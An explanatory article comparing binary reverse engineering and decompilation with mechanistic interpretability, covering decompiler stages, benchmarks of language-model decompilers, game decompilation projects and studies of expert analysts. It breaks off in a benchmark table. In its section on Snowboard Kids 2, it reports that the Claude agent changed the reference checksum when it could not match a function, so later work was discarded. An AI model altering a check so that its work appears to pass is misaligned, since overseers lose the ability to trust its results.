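# Binary reverse engineering and decompilation as an analogue to neural network interpretability

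## What do a compiled program and a trained network have in common?

Binary reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Security researchers use it to study malicious software, look for flaws in commercial products and check what an update changed. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field. Its researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and since at least 2021 they have described this as reverse engineering too, with the network in place of the compiled program. The best-known statement of the comparison is Chris Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which uses reverse engineering to draw conclusions about interpretability.

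### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, with names chosen for human readers. A compiler translates this text into machine instructions, which a processor can run. Each instruction is a few bytes long and stands for an elementary step, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another point in the program. GCC, a widely used free compiler, does the translation in up to four stages. Preprocessing expands shorthand and pastes in shared files. Compilation proper turns the result into assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. Assembly converts that notation into bytes, and linking joins the pieces into one executable file, called the binary.

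A compiler might turn the line y = x + 5 into three instructions, which load the number at one memory location, add 5 to it and store the sum at another. The processor doesn't need the names x and y, and vendors often ship stripped binaries, from which they have removed any names and debugging information the compiler left in.

Reverse engineers work in the opposite direction. Disassembly translates the bytes back into readable processor instructions. This step is easy, and the effort goes into understanding the instructions, according to Neel Nanda's account of a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Decompilation goes further and reconstructs higher-level code that usually resembles C, but some information is lost. Analysts can study a program without running it (static analysis) or run it and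 observe or alter its execution (dynamic analysis).

### From training data to weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. In a typical case a neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The numbers w and b are the weights, or parameters, which stay fixed once training is over. The result a is an activation, which changes with the input. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, but they do not choose the weights, which usually start out random. A training program then runs the network on examples, measures its error against some objective, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

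In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compared the two processes. A programmer turns a goal into source code, which a compiler turns into a binary. Training turns an objective directly into a network's parameters, with no equivalent of source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability, as he described it, aims to supply an equivalent of the missing source code. A reverse engineer recovers, at least in outline, source code that once existed, but an interpretability researcher has no assurance that there is anything comparable to recover.

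*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studies an exception, small networks that nobody trained. The researchers gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of simple video games, and it wrote the weights of networks that play them. Models given this task seem to design a rule-based strategy first and then choose weights that implement it. The researchers then gave Astra's network for the game Breakout to two language models, which could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each translated it into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. At recognising handwritten digits, a task that no short program does well, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same design. So weights can be quite readable when they were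 chosen to implement a plan. The Breakout network also uses only about 4% of its weights, while a network trained on such a game in the ordinary way uses nearly all of them, so the result gives little reason to expect trained networks to be as readable.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Most attempts to read a trained network start from its activations, which are numerous. In GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, they include a list of 12,288 numbers for every word or word fragment in the input, and each of the model's 96 layers updates that list.

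A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually taken to be a direction in its activations. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, the strength of the feature on a given input is the dot product v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ. In the simplest case, the direction lines up with a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and one that responds to cars.

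The definition of a feature is not firmly settled. Olah is dissatisfied with "a meaningful property of the input" because it excludes features that people do not understand. He would rather define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. Bereska and Gavves (2024) take a similar view in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Neither version includes a test for whether the decomposition is finished.

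Many neurons respond to more than one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If two features rarely occur together, the overlap between their directions seldom causes an error. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to rebuild x from h. When the features occur often, the network keeps only as many as h has dimensions. As they become rarer, it keeps more, up to five features in two dimensions.

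A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling overlapping features apart again. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, and training pushes nearly all the strengths f to zero on any one input. Researchers then look at which inputs make a given f large and try to name it. The 2026 paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead decomposes the network's weights, on the grounds that this assumes less about the form of the network's computation.

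A circuit is a subset of a network's features or components, with their connections, that carries out a behaviour. The car neuron in InceptionV1, for example, draws on window and wheel features, with positive weights for windows near the top of the field of view and wheels near the bottom. Such a claim can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes. Olah and colleagues used their understanding of the curve neurons to set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. The replacement behaved much like the trained neurons, although the originals also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers could not explain.

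### The correspondence, row by row

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), published a year before Olah's essay, compared a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to variables or registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. A weight between two hidden layers is just a number until one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to, so the paper labelled each neuron with a feature visualization, an image that a computer adjusts step by step until it excites the neuron strongly. Someone reading assembly code has to invent names for the values in registers to keep track of them, and the paper suggested that these images serve as automatic variable names.

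Olah, who was one of the authors, extended the comparison into a table. The left-hand column below is added here.

| Role | Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The activity | Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| What the analyst has to explain | Program binary | Network parameters |
| What carries it out | Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
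| What changes during a run | Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
| What carries a meaning | Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The first comparison, between a binary and a network's parameters, is the natural one. Both are fixed and complete, and an analyst who has the file can inspect every byte or number. But neither means anything without the machine that runs it. Olah calls network architectures "exotic virtual machines" on which the parameters run.

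Others who know both fields divide instructions from data differently. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Nelson Elhage describes the layers of a language model as the instructions and the weights as their operands, the values on which the instructions act. On this view, two networks with the same architecture run the same instructions and differ only in their data. A listing of instructions, which gives the analyst of an ordinary binary a starting point, would be identical for both.

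A program's memory and a network's activations both hold intermediate results and are visible only during a run. Nanda observes that the split between static and dynamic analysis also carries over, since one can study the weights or run the network on various inputs and watch what happens. Most interpretability work requires running the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that when a language model receives only the weights as text and cannot run the network, its task is closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

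Olah's argument depends mostly on the last row. Memory is a long run of bytes, and a reverse engineer has to decide which bytes belong together before working out what they represent. Hardware makes this easier. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing per byte instead of scattering it over unrelated bits. Olah sees something similar in layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Polysemantic neurons are the cases where this does not happen. Yona considers the last row the big difference between the two fields, because software mostly represents its inputs in standard, well-known ways, whereas finding a network's representations takes a great deal of work.

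### Why a description can be easier than the behaviour

Olah's main argument starts from a difficulty that every approach to interpretability faces, which is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. The digit classifier from the experiment by Goworek and colleagues takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, so nobody can establish what the network does by checking them all.

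One reply is that only realistic inputs matter. Olah once favoured this reply but came to think that it does not help enough, since natural images can still vary in a very large number of ways. For example, any object could enter the picture from any side. Other researchers avoid the difficulty by giving up on the general question and studying either toy networks with few inputs or how a network behaves near a single example.

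Reverse engineers face input spaces just as large. They read the code instead of checking every input, and the code's length does not grow exponentially with the size of the input. An instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers covers 2¹²⁸ cases, and someone who knows what addition is understands all of them. A network's parameters are a finite description in the same sense. The digit classifier has about 26,500 parameters, which is a lot to read but far fewer than 2⁷⁸⁴.

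To understand y = x + 5, one has to know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes only how one activation affects another, so understanding it requires knowing what those activations represent. But activations, like inputs, form a high-dimensional space, so the original difficulty returns inside the network. Programmers can understand memory because it divides into variables that they can consider one at a time. If activations divide into features in the same way, each weight describes how one feature affects another. Otherwise, the analyst has a finite description of the network but can't read it. Olah allows for special cases, such as simplified language models whose operations one can express directly in terms of inputs and outputs, but otherwise considers finding these features "arguably" the central task of the field. He ranks it above finding modules because a program written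 as one giant function is hard to follow, but one without coherent variables would be far worse.

The argument establishes that an object of manageable length exists and fully determines the behaviour. Whether people can understand that object is an empirical question, and it is unclear what form the understanding should take. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as a specification that might be as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In his 2023 talk, Olah said he did not mean turning networks into something like Python, because the weights, once labelled, are already the code. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

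### A hopeful conclusion and a cautionary one

Olah draws two conclusions from the comparison, and people who cite it do not always distinguish them. The hopeful one is that a network's size need not prevent people from understanding it. The largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters, but Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people can often understand such programs eventually.

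The cautionary conclusion is that interpretability should be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so nobody should expect short explanations or a standard recipe. In the talk he guessed that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, though he conceded that he did not know much about reverse engineering ordinary software. The two conclusions are compatible because "eventually" allows for any amount of effort, and "at least as difficult" does not mean impossible.

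The hopeful conclusion depends on what analysts of large binaries achieve. Yona told Nanda that reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program; they look for the part that matters to them and translate as few instructions as they can. If that is typical, operating systems are "understood" in a narrower sense than Olah's sentence suggests, and the precedent is not enough to support a safety claim about everything a network might do. The conclusion also depends on how much of the analysts' success is due to tools. Florian Magin, a reverse engineer who has worked on automating his craft, argues that much of it is feasible today only because tools developed over decades handle the parts that a machine can do. For networks, the relevant evidence is whether researchers can find features that account for nearly all of a network's activity, and whether explanations of small circuits can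 be combined into an explanation of the whole.

To assess the cautionary conclusion, one would want to compare the hours that skilled teams spent on the hardest known binaries with the hours that comparable explanations of networks have taken. One would also want to know which aids to analysts survive compilation but have no counterpart in network weights, and what theory rules out for both. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, change any weight and rerun the same network as often as they like. Olah's "at least" would be wrong if such access, or automation, made networks easier to reverse engineer than a large program.

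## What does compiling remove, and how much can a decompiler restore?

A compiler has to preserve what a program does, but not how the programmer described it. The C function below adds up the value of a shop's unsold stock.

```c
struct item {
    int   id;
    int   price;        /* in cents */
    short quantity;
    char  sold;
};

/* Sold items stay on the list until the monthly audit. */
int stock_value(struct item *items, int n) {
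    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (!items[i].sold)
            total += items[i].price * items[i].quantity;
    return total;
}
```

The first part defines a record, which takes up 12 bytes in memory: four for the id, four for the price, two for the quantity, one for the sold marker and one left unused so that the next record starts at a multiple of four. An optimising compiler for a 64-bit Intel-compatible processor might turn the function into these fifteen instructions. The explanations after the semicolons are for the reader and are not in the binary.

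```
        xor    eax, eax            ; eax = 0
        test   esi, esi
        jle    done                ; finish if esi is zero or negative
        movsxd rsi, esi            ; widen esi to 64 bits
        lea    rdx, [rsi+rsi*2]    ; rdx = 3 * rsi
        lea    rcx, [rdi+rdx*4]    ; rcx = rdi + 12 * rsi
next:   cmp    byte [rdi+10], 0
        jne    skip                ; skip if the byte at rdi+10 is not zero
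        movsx  edx, word [rdi+8]   ; load two bytes as a signed number
        imul   edx, dword [rdi+4]  ; multiply by the four bytes at rdi+4
        add    eax, edx            ; add the product to eax
skip:   add    rdi, 12             ; move on 12 bytes
        cmp    rdi, rcx
        jne    next                ; repeat until rdi reaches rcx
done:   ret                        ; return eax
```

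The comments, the record definition and the names are gone. So is the counter i, because the compiler replaced it with a more efficient method, moving an address forward 12 bytes at a time until it reaches the end of the list. The id does not appear at all, because this function never uses it. The compiler could also have inlined the function, copying its body into whatever code calls it, which would leave no separate function to find.

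Compiling preserves everything the processor needs, including the exact arithmetic and constants such as 12. It also preserves requests to the operating system and any text the program displays. If the code that calls this function passes the result to a printing routine along with the text "Stock value", an analyst can quickly tell that the result is a stock value, which they could not have worked out from the fifteen instructions alone.

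### From bytes to readable code

The main tools are IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja. IDA is a commercial product whose decompiler is called Hex-Rays, and the US National Security Agency distributes Ghidra for free. All three work through roughly the same stages, which *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes before testing several decompilers. Automatic analysis of a large binary can take hours.

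**Loading.** The loader reads the file's header to determine which processor the program is for, which parts of the file belong at which memory addresses, and where execution begins.

**Separating code from data.** Intel instructions vary in length, and programs may store data between them. A disassembler that starts one byte too late can produce a plausible listing of instructions that never run. Tools therefore often start at a known entry point and follow the jumps and calls. When the program computes a destination as it runs, they use heuristics, and no procedure separates code from data correctly in every program.

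**Finding functions.** If an instruction calls an address directly, a function almost certainly starts there. Functions that the program reaches only through a stored address are harder to find, so tools look for the instructions that functions typically start with. The stock function doesn't start with any of these, so a tool could miss it.

The tool builds a **control-flow graph** by dividing the instructions into straight-line blocks and connecting them by their jumps. The stock function has six blocks, and the jump back to "next" shows that it contains a loop.

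**Lifting.** The tool translates the instructions into an intermediate language, such as Ghidra's P-code, that makes side effects explicit. For example, the `test` instruction sets some status bits and the `jle` instruction reads them. Lifting and simplification turn the pair into one condition, "`esi` is at most zero". Later stages work on the intermediate language, so they don't need a separate version for each processor.

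**Tracking data flow.** The tool works out where each value comes from and where the program uses it. The stock function reads rdi and esi before writing to them, and on Linux these registers carry a function's first two arguments, so the function takes two parameters.

**Inferring types.** The jle instruction treats its operand as signed, so the second parameter is signed. The load at rdi+8 is signed too. But the low 32 bits of a product are the same for signed and unsigned numbers, so the code doesn't show whether a price can be negative. The decompiler still has to give the price a type, usually the ordinary signed one.

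**Rebuilding loops and conditionals.** Finally, the tool looks for arrangements of blocks that correspond to loops and if-statements, uses goto where nothing fits, and prints the result. In the style of Ghidra, the output would look something like this:

```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1;
  long lVar2;

  iVar1 = 0;
  if (0 < param_2) {
    lVar2 = param_1 + (long)param_2 * 12;
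    do {
      if (*(char *)(param_1 + 10) == 0) {
        iVar1 = iVar1 + *(short *)(param_1 + 8) * *(int *)(param_1 + 4);
      }
      param_1 = param_1 + 12;
    } while (param_1 != lVar2);
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

This is correct, but hard to read. The decompiler has treated the address of the list as a plain number and left the record as a set of offsets. An analyst who has seen the "Stock value" text might define a record type, rename everything and end up with this:

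```c
struct rec { int unknown0; int unit_price; short count; char excluded; };

int total_value(struct rec *r, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (r[i].excluded == 0)
            total += r[i].count * r[i].unit_price;
    return total;
}
```

The analyst's version is close to the original, but the evidence for its parts varies a great deal.

| Part of the reconstruction | Evidence in the machine code | Status |
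|---|---|---|
| Each record is 12 bytes long | The address advances by 12 | Deduction |
| The count is a signed 16-bit number | The load instruction is signed | Deduction |
| The price is signed | None | Default choice |
| Two fields are a price and a count | The program multiplies them and adds up the products | Guess, supported by the text string |
| The marker means "excluded" | Records with a non-zero marker don't count | Guess, and vaguer than "sold" |
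| The first four bytes hold something | The function skips them | Unknown until another function uses them |

A decompiler can deduce so much because each instruction has a documented meaning and compilers follow conventions about registers and memory. A neural network's activations follow no such conventions, so naming a feature is closer to guesswork, like choosing the word "excluded", than to deduction, like finding the number 12.

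### Types and names

A wrong default can change what the decompiled code does. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a function that checks five signed numbers in turn and reports the first that is not positive. The decompiler angr produced a tidy chain of conditions but made all five parameters unsigned, so its version returned the wrong answer for negative inputs. Ghidra's version was correct but much uglier, with arithmetic on the result of a comparison.

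Record boundaries are also easy to lose. The stock function steps through its records at regular intervals, which reveals them, but a single record among a function's local variables has no such pattern. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows Ghidra turning a record with three fields into three unrelated variables once the debugging information is gone.

Their benchmark measures how well language models can restore types and names. They compiled open-source programs once with debugging information and once without. From the first version they recorded which variable occupies each byte of a function's working memory, then used these positions to find the correct names and types for variables in the second. They removed duplicates and very short functions, replaced every name and type in Ghidra's output with a placeholder such as VAR1, and asked the models to restore the originals.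 The test set has 40,000 functions across four processor types and four optimisation levels.

Won and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. The scoring gives credit for synonyms in names, so "get_file_name" scores 0.8 when the original was "extract_trim_name", but types have to match exactly. The researchers had fine-tuned all seven models, which had 13 to 15 billion parameters each, on 160,000 similar functions.

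The models scored poorly. For function names, the best score was 0.38 on 32-bit Intel code and 0.16 on 64-bit. For variable names on 64-bit Intel code, the best score was 0.21 without optimisation and below 0.07 with it. For types, no model reached 0.06 on any processor.

These numbers probably understate what is possible. The newest models tested date from 2025, the researchers left out the large commercial ones, and some answers were incomplete or ran out of space. Exact-match scoring also counts a type as wrong if it has the right layout but the wrong name. Often there is no single right name. Won and colleagues cite earlier research in which two developers had only a 6.9% chance of independently choosing the same name for a function. Scores also depend heavily on the test data. One earlier tool for naming functions scored 0.715 in its developers' evaluation and no more than 0.351 in another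 team's.

### Does the output behave like the original?

Analysts can live with bad names if the code is right. To measure how often it is, Liu, Raff and Micinski (*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, 2026) fuzzed each original function, running it on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. They then ran the decompiled version on the same inputs and compared the return values and changes to memory. Agreement on every tested input does not prove that two functions are equivalent, so the match rates are upper bounds.

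On 291 functions from open-source libraries, with a median length of 23 lines, Ghidra's output compiled 75% of the time and matched the original 74% of the time. Hex-Rays's output compiled 81% of the time and matched 78% of the time. Code that compiled was therefore nearly always correct. The tools did much worse on 287 longer functions that have known security flaws and rely on record types specific to their projects. Only 30% of Ghidra's versions of these functions compiled, and 27% matched the original.

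Whole programs are harder still. Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote 240 small test functions, grouped them into eight source files and compiled these in different ways to get 640 binaries. They ran five decompilers on the binaries and gave a language model up to 50 attempts to repair the output so that it compiled. With the best combination of decompiler and model, 22.3% of the rebuilt programs behaved at least partly like the original, but only 1.2% printed exactly the same output. The choice of decompiler changed the results by a factor of 20, and the choice of repair model by a factor of 1.6.

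The gap between 74% and 1.2% is partly due to different tests, but errors also accumulate across functions. If each function had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a program of 30 functions would be entirely right about 4% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to explaining a network by combining explanations of its circuits. Binary analysts mostly avoid the problem because they need only a few functions to be right and can check those against the assembly.

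The most readable code is not always the most accurate. In tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues, the most aggressive optimisation setting gave the least readable output but the highest rate of correct behaviour. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that standard measures of textual similarity to the original also barely predicted which outputs were correct. It tested Meta's LLMCompiler, a language model trained for this kind of task, on randomly generated programs. The model got 33% right when the binaries were unoptimised and 63% when they were heavily optimised, well ahead of two conventional tools.

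### Language-model decompilers

Some language models translate assembly directly into C, while others rewrite the output of Ghidra or Hex-Rays into cleaner code. Developers often judge these models by whether the result compiles or passes a few fixed tests. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) found that the evaluations of several systems measured whether the output compiles.

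Liu, Raff and Micinski show that decompiled code can compile, and even pass tests, without matching the original. LLM4Decompile, a model that rewrites Ghidra's output, raised the share of library functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original from 74% to 62%. One function in their tests converts a position in a grid to coordinates, working in bands six columns wide with a narrower band at the end. Another model, SK2Decompile, used one variable for both the fixed width of six and the adjustable width of the last band. Its version passed all ten tests that came with the function because none of them reached the last band, but it matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs.

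The trouble arises when a model fills gaps that a conventional decompiler leaves visible. An expression such as `*(int *)(param_1 + 4)` is unpleasant to read, but the analyst can see that nobody has worked out what is stored there. To turn it into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name and type that the binary does not contain. Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, against 20% of the rest. Harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors, so this does not prove that the inventions caused the errors. However, a system that edited Ghidra's output only lightly stayed close to Ghidra's accuracy, with 69% matching.

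A decompiler's mistakes can hide security flaws. For 25 of the 287 functions with known flaws, LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled but no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw. Ghidra's own output had no such cases. Anyone testing the rewritten code for that flaw would have concluded that it wasn't there.

The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models, which may make fewer mistakes. But the problem also affects systems in which a language model plans and carries out the whole analysis. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) found that all the systems it reviewed start by decompiling the binary, mostly with Ghidra or IDA, so any decompiler mistake reaches the model as if it were part of the program. Interpretability has a similar hazard, because a fluent label written by a language model can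 make a feature look explained even when the label is wrong, while an unlabelled feature is easy to recognize as unexplained.

### Matching decompilation

Matching decompilation has a much stricter standard. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* defines it as writing C code that compiles to machine code identical to the original byte for byte, so even a different choice of register counts as a failure. This requires the original compiler and settings. The practice is popular among fans of old video games, who can check a finished game simply by building all of it and comparing its checksum, a short number computed from all the bytes, with that of the original.

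Fans finished decompiling Super Mario 64 in 2019 after about two years, and a team of volunteers took nearly two years to decompile The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, according to VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*. The same team began decompiling its sequel, Majora's Mask, in March 2021 and took over three and a half years, Nintendo Life (2024) reported. The volunteers worked in their spare time, so these calendar times are a poor guide to the hours of work involved. But the projects show that people can account for every instruction of a commercial program from the 1990s.

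Language models have changed this work quickly. Chris Lewis at first chose which functions of the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2 to decompile and used coding agents as assistants. He wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that he didn't think relying on agents alone would get anyone far. By December 2025 he was letting Anthropic's Claude work through functions unattended for eight hours or more. He wrote in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that he had made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

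This approach took the project from about 25% to 58% of the code. Lewis then had the agent start with functions that resembled ones it had already solved, which helped raise the figure to around 75%. In early January progress stalled with 157 functions left. Claude more or less gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions, and it struggled with graphics code and mathematics. For months, neither Lewis nor Claude could match one function of just 86 instructions, even though Lewis knew that it computed an inverse square root. At one point the agent could not get a function to match and changed the reference checksum instead, so Lewis had to discard all the work that came after. He describes this in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, where he wondered whether the project had stalled for good.

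Lewis reported in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that the last functions had been decompiled a little under two years after the project began in September 2024. OpenAI's Codex was the most effective model on the final ten, though Lewis gives more credit to the other enthusiasts who answered his questions and solved functions themselves. The project took at least as long as the one for Ocarina of Time, but the games and the teams differ too much for this comparison to measure the speed-up. Lewis's before-and-after figures are better evidence, although they come from one project and the easy functions were done first.

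### Why identical bytes are not the whole answer

A byte-for-byte match shows that the rewritten source does what the original does, since both compile to the same machine code. But many different sources compile to the same bytes. The stock function would compile to the same fifteen instructions if its author had called it "f" and written no comments. A match therefore gives no evidence about names or comments, and only limited evidence about how the programmer arranged the code. The comment about the monthly audit, which explains why sold items are still in the list, can't be recovered from the binary alone.

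Trying to match the bytes can even move the source further from what the programmer wrote. Lewis tried a permuter, a program that makes millions of small random changes to the source in the hope that one produces the right bytes. It introduced loops that run exactly once and reused variables for no reason. Claude then treated these oddities as clues, and Lewis eventually removed the tool. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Lewis's view that a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written, which the checksum can't test.

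Even finished decompilation projects can lack meaningful names and documentation. According to its project page, the *Super Mario 64* decompilation is complete and reproduces five releases of the game, but naming and documentation are still in progress. *Snowboard Kids 2* still has many functions with machine-generated names and many records that nobody has tidied up. Lewis found a previously unknown cheat code while documenting how the game handles cheat codes, a task that does not change the compiled bytes.

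No compiler turns a description of a neural network circuit into the weights that training produced, so researchers can't verify the description with a checksum and can only compare behaviour. The curve circuit that Olah and colleagues set by hand, for example, left out many small weights. A matching decompilation can't leave anything out, because the new source has to compile to every byte of the original, including the bytes that nobody understands.

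## How do analysts make sense of an unfamiliar binary?

Most analysts read only as much of a program as they need to answer a narrow question, such as what a piece of malware does or whether a product has a security flaw. The fans who decompiled Super Mario 64, by contrast, had to account for every instruction.

### Watching experts work

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues observed 16 reverse engineers who analyse malware or look for security flaws. Each reopened a program they had recently worked on and repeated the analysis while the interviewer asked about their decisions. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, but the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

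Participants usually began with an overview, since none knew in advance how their program was organised. Fifteen listed the text strings in the binary and its calls to library and operating-system functions, and seven ran the program to see what it did. One participant was studying trial software that displayed a pop-up about its limited features. There was nowhere to enter a code, so he guessed that the program checked its licence online. He then searched the binary for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

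After the overview, analysts skimmed the functions that looked promising, searching for what the researchers call beacons, patterns that an experienced reader recognises. One malware analyst noticed the addresses of several well-known websites, calls that open connections, and a test for a non-zero result, and concluded that the function was checking for internet access. When analysts recognised nothing, they fell back on simple rules. One analyst starts with the largest function, and another avoids any function that the program calls from a hundred different places, because it is probably an error check.

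Participants formed guesses by skimming, then tested them with small experiments. Thirteen of the 16 ran the program under chosen conditions, mostly in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory. One analyst suspected that some malware used the Blowfish cipher, so he downloaded an open-source version and ran both on a file of zeros to compare the results. Nine participants sometimes read code line by line, but Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One stopped partway through a function in a practice program when he saw it count from 0 to 51, because he took this to be a deck of cards and didn't need to know more.

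The participants already knew how their analyses had turned out, so they may have left some dead ends out of their demonstrations. The study also can't show whether the analysts who read least are the most effective.

### How much do experts skip?

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo et al., 2022) gave 33 experts and 39 novices the same two programs, totaling 353 lines of source code. Participants had to work out what would make each program print a success message. One, a server, printed it after three clients connected, and the other printed it when given a sorted list of at least four numbers. Participants saw only assembly code and had no decompiler or debugger. The test website blurred every block of instructions except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

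The experts took 92 minutes on average to solve both, and the novices took 340. This comparison exaggerates the value of experience, because the researchers counted everyone who took more than 172 minutes as a novice. Grouping participants by how often they said they reverse engineer binaries gives a fairer comparison. The least experienced group averaged 301 minutes, and the three people who said they do it daily averaged 40.

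At the experts' average speed, analyzing a program with a million lines of source code would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years, even if large programs were no harder per line than small ones. Decompilers would reduce that time, but analysts of large programs would still have to be selective.

In these small programs, though, experts still looked at most of the code. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, the median expert never looked at 24, and the median novice never looked at 6. In the list program, even the five fastest experts visited between 60% and 80% of the blocks. They could not skip much, since about 61% of the blocks were necessary for the solution. Experts dismissed irrelevant code more quickly than novices. They looked at 22% of the blocks only once and for under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Mantovani and colleagues also found that novices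 kept returning to code they had already seen, averaging 4,326 block visits compared with 1,368 for experts.

In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) studied people in a 24-hour matching decompilation contest, where participants had to write source code that compiled to exactly the original binary. More than 150 people worked on 23 binaries in five programming languages and produced over 300 perfect solutions. The researchers chose this strict standard because informal descriptions leave out details, such as what a function that averages a list of integers does when the list is empty.

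### Looking for shortcuts

The reverse engineer Itay Yona told Nanda that he considers full decompilation a huge waste of time. He starts with educated guesses about how the program works, then looks for the few pieces of information he needs to determine which guess is right. Experts ask what a piece of code is for and study the details only once they know that it matters, while beginners often follow every variable through memory.

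One of his examples is finding the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. An incorrect number causes a pop-up, and programs create such pop-ups by calling the system function MessageBoxA. The analyst sets a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every call to this function and then enters a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers shows which call created the pop-up. The analyst then follows the call stack, a record of which function called which, back to the code that rejected the number, and can ignore nearly everything else in a very large program.

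This works because the analyst knows in advance that a pop-up has to involve a particular function. Similarly, Yona would guess that a large block of code decompresses images if it does a lot of floating-point multiplication and the image-loading code calls it. Researchers have no such shortcut with neural networks, because they first have to find the representations, which is much harder. Nanda suggests training a small network to do the same task, working out how it does it, and searching the large network for similar patterns. He would treat a match only as informal evidence.

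Magin objects that Yona's account leaves out the automated tools analysts need to read so selectively. Votipka and colleagues' observations support this. Fifteen of their participants listed strings inside a disassembler, where a few clicks lead from a string to the code that uses it, and none used the standard command that only prints the strings. Nine relied on a decompiler.

Magin also pointed out that compilers usually keep functions separate, which saves space, and he doubted that networks would be divided as neatly. If he is right, interpretability researchers can't simply adopt the experts' habits. They first need tools that divide a network into parts and show where each part is used, accurately enough that researchers can rely on them when deciding what to ignore.

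### How well do AI agents do?

Language-model agents can now attempt the whole process with the same tools as people, and they are fast on small exercises. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on crackmes, practice programs that accept only a correct password, serial number or file. They generated 12 for the test, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code, and allowed five minutes for each. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. GPT-5.5 took less than two minutes on average and cost $0.86. On eight crackmes from the internet, which had more complicated code, the models solved only three, two and one, respectively. Agents sometimes found the code that checked the password but kept exploring until time ran out.

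Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench*, last updated in August 2026, is a much harder test. Its 19 programs average about 16,900 lines of code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing them from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. The developers compiled the programs in different ways, often adding protection against analysis, to produce 262 versions. Each version has six tasks, for a total of 1,572. The table shows the average number of tasks each model completed per version, out of six, followed by the share of versions on which it completed all six.

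| Type of program | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
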